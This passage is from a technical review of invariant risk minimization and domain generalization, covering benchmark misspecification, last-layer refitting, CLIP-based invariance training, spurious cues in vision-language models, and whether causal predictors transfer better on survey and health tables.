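Some benchmark designers avoid the kind of change that IRM needs. *NICO++* (2023) measures how much the inputs and the labelling rule each change between domains. Of the nine datasets it plots, its own has the largest change in inputs and the smallest change in the rule. The paper presents this as a strength, and for many methods it is, but such a small change in the rule leaves IRM's penalty little to detect.

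Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make a more general objection. On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in the test domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If unstable features did serious harm on these benchmarks, a model that relied on them more should be more accurate in the training domains and less accurate in the test domain.

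A small calculation shows how far a correlation has to weaken before it does harm. Suppose that the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ and that two features are Gaussian given the label, with variance 1. The stable feature has mean $y$ everywhere. The unstable feature has mean $y$ in training and $my$ in the test. A classifier that adds the stable feature to $b$ times the unstable one is right in the test with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below

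$$\frac{1 + bm}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}.$$

| Weight $b$ on the unstable feature | Training | Test, $m = 0.7$ | Test, $m = 0$ | Test, $m = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 89% | 81% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 89% | 76% | 50% |

At $m = 0.7$ the unstable feature is weaker than in training but still useful, so a method that removed it would lose accuracy. The classifier that is best in training, with $b = 1$, does worse than the stable one only when $m$ is below $\sqrt2 - 1$, or about 0.41. On a benchmark with a milder shift, ERM would score higher than a method that had fully achieved IRM's goal.

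Salaudeen and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on unstable features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark fails if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the new data (Stanford HAI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, 2025).

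They then audited datasets from DomainBed, WILDS and elsewhere. Most showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were suitable for testing robustness to unstable features. To find better tests, they suggested looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations.

Medical images show why such tests matter. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on this collection but misses undiagnosed patients.

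However, accuracy on the line does not prove that unstable features are harmless, because networks also differ in how well they recognise the stable feature. For example, one network might represent the stable feature with mean $0.5y$ and another with mean $1.5y$, while both represent an unstable feature with mean $0.5y$ in training and $-0.5y$ in the test. With the weights that are best in training, the first network scores 76% in training and 50% in the test, and the second scores 94% and 90%. The network with higher training accuracy also has higher test accuracy, but both would do better in the test without the unstable feature, at 69% and 93%.

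Pooling different kinds of images can also hide harm. Later in 2025, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched the test sets of common benchmarks for groups of images on which models with higher training accuracy did worse (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). They found groups that made sense as categories and sometimes covered more than half of the test set. Such a search will always turn up some groups by chance, so their size and coherence are more persuasive than their existence.

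If those groups are real, the same benchmarks could still be useful, provided that researchers report results for each group separately. The objection therefore weakens the evidence against IRM but does not support IRM, which would still have to outperform the alternatives on the valid tests.

### Whether the encoder or the decoder is at fault

When a network classifies a land bird on a lake as a water bird, either its encoder has not learned what the bird looks like or its decoder gives the background too much weight. IRM trains the encoder to discard the background, which is unnecessary if the encoder already contains good features and only the decoder is wrong.

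Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in 2022 by training a network with ERM, freezing everything except the last layer, and refitting that layer on a small set of images in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. Refitting raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy to about the level of much more elaborate methods. The encoder had evidently learned features of the birds and the hair, even though the original last layer relied heavily on the background and on gender.

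The Gaussian example works the same way. With an encoder that passes on both features, the ERM weights give 50% accuracy at $m = -1$. Refitting only the decoder, on data where the unstable feature has mean zero, moves that feature's weight to zero and returns accuracy to 84%. The invariant-subspace methods described earlier also improved ERM networks on Waterbirds without changing the encoder.

These datasets are favourable cases. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* notes that the misleading signal in Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST occupies few dimensions and shifts strongly, while the shifts in DomainBed-style data are subtle and spread over many dimensions. Refitting also needs examples that break the correlation, with labels for both the target and the misleading feature. If no healthy patient in a hospital's data has a chest tube, reweighting those data cannot separate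 the tube from the disease.

In 2022, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski tested whether ERM learns sufficient features for unseen domains. They froze ERM's encoder and refitted the last layer with labelled data that included the test domain. Accuracy rose so much that they concluded ERM may already learn such features. A real user has no labels from the test domain, so the refitted accuracy measures what the encoder makes possible rather than what a user could achieve.

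Their own method, domain-adjusted regression, is therefore meant to find a better decoder without those labels. It shifts and rescales each domain's features to a common mean and covariance, then fits one linear decoder to the adjusted features. This adjustment suits domains whose features differ, for example because of a new camera or a different stain on a tissue slide. It would not help if only the relation between the features and the label changed.

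In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) split the error into parts and found that the largest part varies with the method, the dataset and the length of training. On Colored MNIST, most methods failed because their features were invariant only in the training domains. On the tissue slides from WILDS, enforcing invariance made the features worse in unseen hospitals. They suggest concentrating on the decoder and giving it a rich set of features.

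### Why the penalty may need a rich encoder

IRM's penalty can select among features that a network has already learned, but it does little to help the network learn new ones. On Colored MNIST, a network that has learned only colour can satisfy the constraint only by ignoring its input. A strong penalty applied too early therefore pushes the network towards the null predictor before it can recognise digits.

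Waiting too long is also a problem, because the IRMv1 penalty almost vanishes once a network has memorised its training images. The Colored MNIST recipe avoids both problems with 190 steps of ordinary training, a number that had to be tuned.

In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou showed that methods of this type generally have this difficulty. The methods' results depended heavily on how long the network had first been trained with ERM, and the penalties tended to be either too strong to optimise or too weak to have the intended effect. To address this, they build the encoder in rounds, each of which trains a network to do well on the examples that the features found so far do not explain, so that it has to learn new ones. They then train a final network to reproduce all the features, and apply the invariance penalty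 only after that.

Vuong and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep many features. Let $g_c(X)$ be the stable information in the input and $g(X)$ the encoder's output. They prove that generalising to every domain requires an encoder that loses none of this information:

$$I\big(g(X),\, g_c(X)\big) = I\big(X,\, g_c(X)\big),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Suppose that a cow's head and its legs each identify it in every training picture. An encoder that keeps only the head is optimal in training and perfectly invariant, but it fails in a domain where tall grass or a fence hides the head.

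This conflicts with the information bottleneck, which penalises high entropy and so would remove the legs. Vuong and colleagues argue that invariance methods can lose stable information in this way without training showing it, and that combining several networks helps because different networks pick up different features. That would explain SWAD's lead, although many researchers attribute it to flatter minima, which is also possible.

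### CLIP and the meaning of an unseen domain

The richest encoders now come from pretraining on huge collections of images and text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that each image's features lie close to those of its own caption. It classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest.

Chen and colleagues connect this to IRM by dividing the words of a caption into class words, such as "dog", and environment words, which describe the setting or style. They collect a list of each from LAION, a large set of captioned web images. They then delete the environment words, swap captions between images of the same class, and continue training CLIP on a mixture of edited and original pairs.

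They prove that an idealised version of this training is equivalent to the two-level IRM problem. In this version, the encoders that best match images to the edited captions are chosen from among those that match images to full captions as well as possible. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that the hidden variables split cleanly into a class part and an environment part.

This method depends heavily on its word list. IRM is supposed to discover unstable features by comparing domains, whereas this method starts from a list of what to ignore. It is closer to removing the colour from Colored MNIST than to detecting that colour is unreliable.

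| Model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.8 | 78.4 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 47.4 | 71.8 |
| IRM | 84.7 | 78.1 | 68.2 | 79.7 | 47.3 | 71.6 |
| CLIP | 97.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| CLIP-IRM, smaller encoder | 95.1 | 78.8 | 83.9 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 83.6 |
| CLIP-IRM, larger encoder | 98.6 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 78.1 | 88.0 |

(The paper prints an average of 83.4 for plain CLIP, but its five scores average 84.4.)

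The smaller CLIP-IRM model beats ERM by 12 points, but plain CLIP beats ERM by slightly more, so the gain comes from pretraining. The effect of the extra training is harder to judge, because CLIP-IRM is reported at two sizes and plain CLIP at only one, so at most one of the two comparisons holds encoder size fixed. The extra training lowered the average by 0.8 points if plain CLIP is the size of the smaller CLIP-IRM model, but raised it by 3.6 if plain CLIP is the size of the larger one, with more than half of that increase coming from VLCS.

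A second experiment provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues adapted both CLIP and CLIP-IRM to new tasks with five existing methods. With all five, starting from CLIP-IRM gave higher accuracy on new classes and new datasets than starting from CLIP.

Pretraining on the web also changes what the test measures. The web is full of sketches, cartoons and clip art, so these styles are hardly new to CLIP. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) had already objected that DomainBed's protocol does not address pretrained weights, which can leak information about the test domain. A high score on PACS may show that the model was trained on similar images before. Such training is a good way to solve the practical problem, but the resulting score is little evidence of invariance.

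### Misleading cues in vision-language models

Broad pretraining does not remove every unstable correlation. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such correlations in models that answer questions about pictures. For example, an umbrella in a sunny picture can lead a model to answer that it is raining.

They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and used GPT-4o and human annotators to pick out the errors that a misleading cue could explain. For each of these, they generated pictures with and without the cue. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

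On the 124 original images, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. All 15 scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores are partly a result of the selection, since GPT-4o had failed on every one of these questions. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test, especially for models that were not used to choose them. One such model, OpenAI's o3, scored 50% on pictures with the cue and 85% on ordinary questions.

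The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning on generated pictures with misleading cues worked better. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, improved from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues that were absent from its fine-tuning data. Its overall performance fell by about 14%, so some of the shortcuts it had unlearned were useful on ordinary questions.

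This was ordinary training (ERM) with no invariance penalty. It was enough once the generated pictures supplied examples that broke the correlations, as the balanced images did for Kirichenko et al.

### Invariance penalties in language models

A few groups have applied IRM's penalty, or a related one, to large language models. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning*, use a total variation penalty when they correct a single fact in a model that handles images and text. They treat the different images and wordings a user might supply as domains. After the model learns how reflections work from one picture of a cat at a mirror, it should apply this to a dog at a mirror but not to a question about counting cats.

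In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) compare their method directly with ERM. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on worked solutions from a stronger model and tested it on reasoning problems from unfamiliar domains. For their method, GPT-4.5 rewrites each problem in mathematical, medical, legal and scientific versions with the same logical structure. During training, the method shrinks the update to any weight for which the four versions' gradients disagree.

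| Test, new domains | ERM | IRM | Matched problems, no penalty | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARB | 65.1% | 69.1% | 75.1% | 79.4% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 61.2% | 64.3% | 70.4% | 74.8% |
| ReClor | 70.3% | 72.7% | 78.4% | 82.1% |

If we include a fourth test, on mathematics, IRM's average accuracy was 3.0 points higher than ERM's in new domains and 1.8 points higher in familiar ones. More than half of the gain in new domains may therefore have little to do with removing unstable features. IRM took 3.8 hours per pass through the data, and ERM took 2.3.

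Plain averaging over the matched problems scored about six points higher than IRM. ERM's scores are close to those of a model that Cheng and colleagues trained on a single domain, which suggests that the standard methods were not trained on the matched problems. If so, the rewritten problems helped more than IRM's penalty did, and shrinking the disputed updates added about another four points.

In the same experiment, accuracy was inflated by about ten points when versions of the same problem appeared in both the training and the test data, because the model could recognise the logical structure. That increase is more than three times IRM's advantage over ERM.

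A gain on one unfamiliar test also does not guarantee a gain on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) measured language models' accuracy on several out-of-domain tests during fine-tuning and compared the results after controlling for accuracy in the training domain. The adjusted accuracies rose together for some pairs of tests, but for others one rose as the other fell. The relationship between the same two tests could also differ between models.

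## Survey and health records: whether causal predictors transfer better

Nobody can list the causal features of a photograph in advance, so the image benchmarks could only compare training methods. In survey and health records each column has a meaning, so an expert can pick out the probable causes and train a model on those alone. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks. Models trained on all the columns transferred at least as well as models trained only on the probable causes in every task.

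### Sixteen tasks and three sets of columns

Each task is to predict a yes-or-no outcome, with some domains used for training and others for testing. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of tables in which the distribution of the data differs between places or groups of people.

| Task | Test domain | All columns | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
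| Diabetes | Respondents who are not white | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting for president | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |

Nastl and Hardt called a column causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. For diabetes, this left education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The "arguably causal" set also includes columns that plausibly affect the target or that may both affect it and be affected by it. Weight and diet, for example, affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Nastl and Hardt treated high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes, so these appear only in the full set.

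For each set of columns, they trained up to 23 kinds of model with 50 settings each, and chose the settings by accuracy in the training domains. Within the margins of error, the full set had the best accuracy in both the training and test domains in all 16 tasks, and the arguably causal set beat the causal one. In seven tasks, models restricted to the causal set did little more than predict the more common label. The full set also lost significantly less accuracy from the training domains to the test domains in seven tasks. The causal set lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where its models predicted the more common label.

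*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the tables. Each cell gives average accuracy in the training domains, then in the test domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 81.2%, 69.9% | 84.8%, 76.7% | 85.2%, 77.0% |
| Neural network | 80.5%, 69.7% | 81.9%, 73.8% | 83.6%, 73.3% |
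| IRM | 67.9%, 61.2% | 68.2%, 63.0% | 71.2%, 64.9% |

For the trees, adding the plausible causes accounts for 6.8 of the 7.1 points gained in the test domains. The remaining columns add 0.3 points for the trees and lower the neural network's score by half a point. The gap between the causal and full sets therefore comes mostly from using a strict causal list that left out plausible causes. Non-causal columns do help in some tasks, but the average benefit is much smaller.

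Using the target's effects as inputs alongside its causes improved accuracy in the test domain in all five tasks that included effects. This was surprising, because a model trained on the effects alone did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two of the tasks it did extremely badly in the test domain.

To check that their results did not depend on how they had sorted the columns, Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of columns in each of 14 tasks. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student answers an online exercise correctly. All the subsets that did so left out the skill being tested, which is one of the clearest causes in the study. The distribution of skills tested differs greatly between the training schools and the test schools.

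### IRM and causal discovery on the same tables

Eight of the tasks had enough training domains for IRM. On these, Nastl and Hardt compared standard models with IRM and four other causally motivated methods, including V-REx and the information-bottleneck version of IRM. None of the five beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal columns, and their accuracy typically fell between the accuracies of standard models trained on the two causal sets. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found features similar to the causes, or may be weak predictors.

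Reddy and colleagues tried 100 settings per method on five tables. In the test domains, the neural network's accuracy averaged 80.9% and IRM's 65.5%. On three of the tables, IRM's accuracy was the same to two decimal places in all five runs. On the income table, it was always 67.91% in training and 60.20% in the test. A network that gives everyone the same answer would produce this pattern, so training probably ended at the null predictor. If so, the comparison reflects the difficulty of optimising IRM more than the value of invariant features.

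Methods that search for causes did no better. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks on which Nastl and Hardt ran it. The PC algorithm, which infers causal structure from conditional independence tests, did so in four of 14 tasks, and it listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (2026) reports a similar problem on simulated tables. A target's Markov boundary is the smallest set of columns that makes all the others uninformative about the target. It normally consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Giving a model the true boundary often improved its predictions substantially, but using a boundary estimated by causal discovery rarely beat using all the columns. One reason is that wrongly leaving out a column and wrongly including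 one harm predictions to very different degrees, and discovery methods do not take this into account.

### When a hidden common cause shifts

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden common causes. When such a cause shifts, as poverty does in the two-towns example, the relation between the recorded causes and the target changes.

As an example, let $U$ be the strength of the local economy, which the survey does not record. Let $X$ be a person's hours of work, $Y$ the person's income and $Z$ the local rent, all in convenient units:

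$$U \sim N(\mu, 1), \quad X \leftarrow U + N(0,1), \quad Y \leftarrow X + U + N(0,1), \quad Z \leftarrow U + N(0, \tfrac12).$$

The training domains have $\mu = -1$ and $\mu = 1$. An extra unit of $X$ always raises $Y$ by 1, but $X$ is also evidence about $U$, and the meaning of that evidence depends on the domain:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = 1.5X + \tfrac12\mu.$$

No encoder of $X$, not even a constant one, satisfies the full IRM constraint, because every group of $X$ values that an encoder could form has a higher average income in the second domain.

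Rent has no effect on income here, but it carries information about the economy. Including it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] = 1.25X + 0.5Z + \tfrac14\mu,$$

so the part that depends on the domain is half as large. The table shows the mean squared error of several predictors, with coefficients fitted to the pooled training data except in the first row.

| Predictor | Training domains | New domain, $\mu = 3$ | Training domains with $X$ set to 10 |
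|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect only: predict $X$ | 3.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Regression on $X$ | 1.7 | 2.6 | 47.4 |
| Regression on $X$ and the domain's average $X$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 103.0 |
| Regression on $X$ and $Z$ | 1.3 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Regression on $X$ and $U$, if $U$ were recorded | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the economy shifts, the true causal coefficient gives the worst predictions. Of the four predictors that use only recorded data, the one that includes the non-causal column does best. The prediction rule in the third row can vary by domain, and it needs a sample of inputs from the new domain but no labels.

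Reddy and colleagues found the same in simulations. In one, $Y$ rose with $X$ within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data produced a negative relationship. IRM and V-REx produced similar errors. Adding summary statistics of each domain's inputs corrected the direction, and adding a column with information about the hidden cause reduced the error further. In another simulation, the error fell as they increased the number of such columns from zero to 20.

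Their evidence that hidden causes shift in real tables is less convincing. They estimated how much the domain reveals about the label once the columns are known, $I(Y; E \mid X)$, where $E$ is the domain. On seven of the eight tables the estimate was between 1.9 and 2.1. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information, so these values are impossible. Mutual information also obeys the identity

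$$I(Y;E \mid X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E \mid Y) - I(X;E),$$

and their estimates of the three terms on the right imply values between 0.02 and 0.42. These are still positive, but a hidden common cause is only one possible explanation. The relation would also change if the columns included effects of the target and the label frequencies differed between domains.

The paper's general theorem also has a gap. It is meant to show that, with a hidden common cause, a model should maximise the information its features carry about the label within each domain, and that the terms measuring differences between domains cancel. When $X$ causes $Y$, the proof assumes both $I(\Phi;E \mid Y) \ge I(\Phi;E)$ and $I(Y;E) \ge I(Y;E \mid \Phi)$, where $\Phi$ stands for the features. By the identity above, both can hold only as equalities. The first is false in the income example because, once $Y$ is known, $X$ has mean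 $Y/2$ and the same variance in both training domains. It then carries no information about the domain, although $X$ alone does. The case for using domain-specific information therefore depends on the examples and simulations.

### Mild shifts and worst-case guarantees

The guarantee for causal predictors concerns the worst case over all interventions on the inputs, including extreme ones, not the error in any particular domain. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a policy set everyone's $X$ to 10. Hours of work would no longer carry information about the economy, and the causal predictor would have the lowest error of the four predictors that use only recorded data.

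Nastl and Hardt accept this guarantee but question how often its assumptions hold. The guarantee requires the table to contain every cause of the target and the target's equation to stay fixed. In their simulations, using all the columns also gave the best predictions, except when the shift was strong and changed only the effects of the target.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the real domains differ too mildly to show the advantage of causes. They simulated a target

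$$y = ax + s\,b \cdot r + N(0,1),$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ stands for the other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. With $s = 1$ in the test, the model that used all the features won. With $s = -1$, the causal model won. If $x$ and $r$ are independent and $V$ is the variance of $b \cdot r$, the expected errors are $1 + (1-s)^2V$ for the full model and $1 + s^2V$ for the causal one. The causal model is therefore better only when $s$ is below one half, so the other features must lose more than half of their influence before removing them pays.

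Machlanski and colleagues also examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each column's relation to the target changes between domains. In three tasks with large performance gaps between the causal and full feature sets, this relation changed most for many supposed causes, such as race and place of birth for income, and hardly changed for many non-causal columns. They conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that there were hidden common causes. A true cause can also look unstable when examined alone, because its correlation with the other causes may differ between domains.

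A direct test of the worst-case claim would need the error in the worst domain. Nastl and Hardt report a single out-of-domain accuracy per task, which for diabetes pools all respondents who are not white. The causal set could have done best in one of those groups, and the pooled accuracy would not show it. However, the full set was at least as good in each of the 16 tasks, not just on average. The mild-shift reply explains why the guarantee can be true and still of no use on these tables, but the tables contain no case in which the guarantee helped.

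Nastl and Hardt mention a medical example in which causal predictors might transfer better. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records would therefore associate asthma with low risk. If doctors used the model to decide whom to treat at home, they would withdraw the care that had kept those patients alive, and the correlation would reverse. Using the model would itself cause this strong intervention.

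For ordinary surveys, Nastl and Hardt suggest approximating the best predictor that uses all columns. They reason that if the domains are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs. The domains of Colored MNIST are also reweighted versions of one another, but their weights depend on the label too, and the best rule in the training domains is usually wrong in the test domain.

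### Methods for hidden causes

In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), much the same group as Reddy and colleagues, later tried to explain why boosted trees do so well on tabular data. Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors that remain. The group argues that this process implicitly finds sets of examples that behave like domains. They report robust performance on simulated and real tabular data, consistent with XGBoost's lead in the comparison above.

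Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, try to weaken the influence of the hidden cause instead. They alter the inputs in ways known to leave the outcome unchanged, such as rotating a picture of a cat. Random changes like this act as a mild intervention on the inputs, because they add variation that the hidden cause did not produce. They prove that, in a linear model, this can reduce the bias in an estimated causal effect but may not remove it. Such changes are hard to find for tabular data. The income example has none, because every change to $X$ changes $Y$.

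A later version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) used Nastl and Hardt's causal labels to test a classifier built from simple yes-or-no rules. On six TableShift datasets, the invariant classifier generally kept selecting causal columns as it grew, whereas the ordinary one could stop. This is evidence that the invariant classifier identifies causes, but identifying causes has not led to better transfer on these datasets.

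### Checking a model after training

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a check that needs no retraining. It works on one column at a time. For each domain, they replace the column's values with values drawn from a reference domain and record the average absolute change in the model's output, $c_e$. The score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_e(c_e)}{(\text{mean of } c_e)^2},$$

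taken over the domains other than the reference. A score of zero is supposed to indicate a cause, and a positive score an unstable column.

For a linear model, $c_e$ is the size of the column's weight times the average distance between old and new values. If those distances are 1 and 3 in two domains, the score is $1/4$ for any nonzero weight. The check can therefore detect an unstable column even when its weight is small, but the score measures only how the column's own distribution shifts and does not use the target.

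The check is exact for a linear model in which the causes have the same distribution in every domain and each domain shifts all the unstable columns by the same amount. It needs at least three domains, and the shifts in the other domains must not all be equally far from the shift in the reference domain. In simulations with shifts of 1, −1 and 0, and the last domain as the reference, the check performed at chance level, while IRM's penalty identified the unstable columns every time. With shifts of −1, 1 and 1, the check was perfect and IRM's penalty was less reliable, because in theory the penalty depends on the squares of the shifts, which are all equal in this case.

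Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that the check will flag a true cause if its distribution differs between domains. This is a serious limitation for surveys. In the two-towns example, the check would flag toxin exposure if there were more towns with different exposure rates. It might also flag education or age in a comparison of regions.

The check was tested on two public tables. In bike-rental records, eight of the 12 columns count as causes, and the best versions of the check had a precision of 75% among their seven top-ranked columns, compared with 67% for columns picked at random. In wine-quality data, six of the 11 columns count as causes, and the versions scored between 50% and 57%, compared with 55% for random picks. The bike data also violate the check's main assumption, because temperature counts as a cause and its average shifted by 6 to 9 °C between domains.
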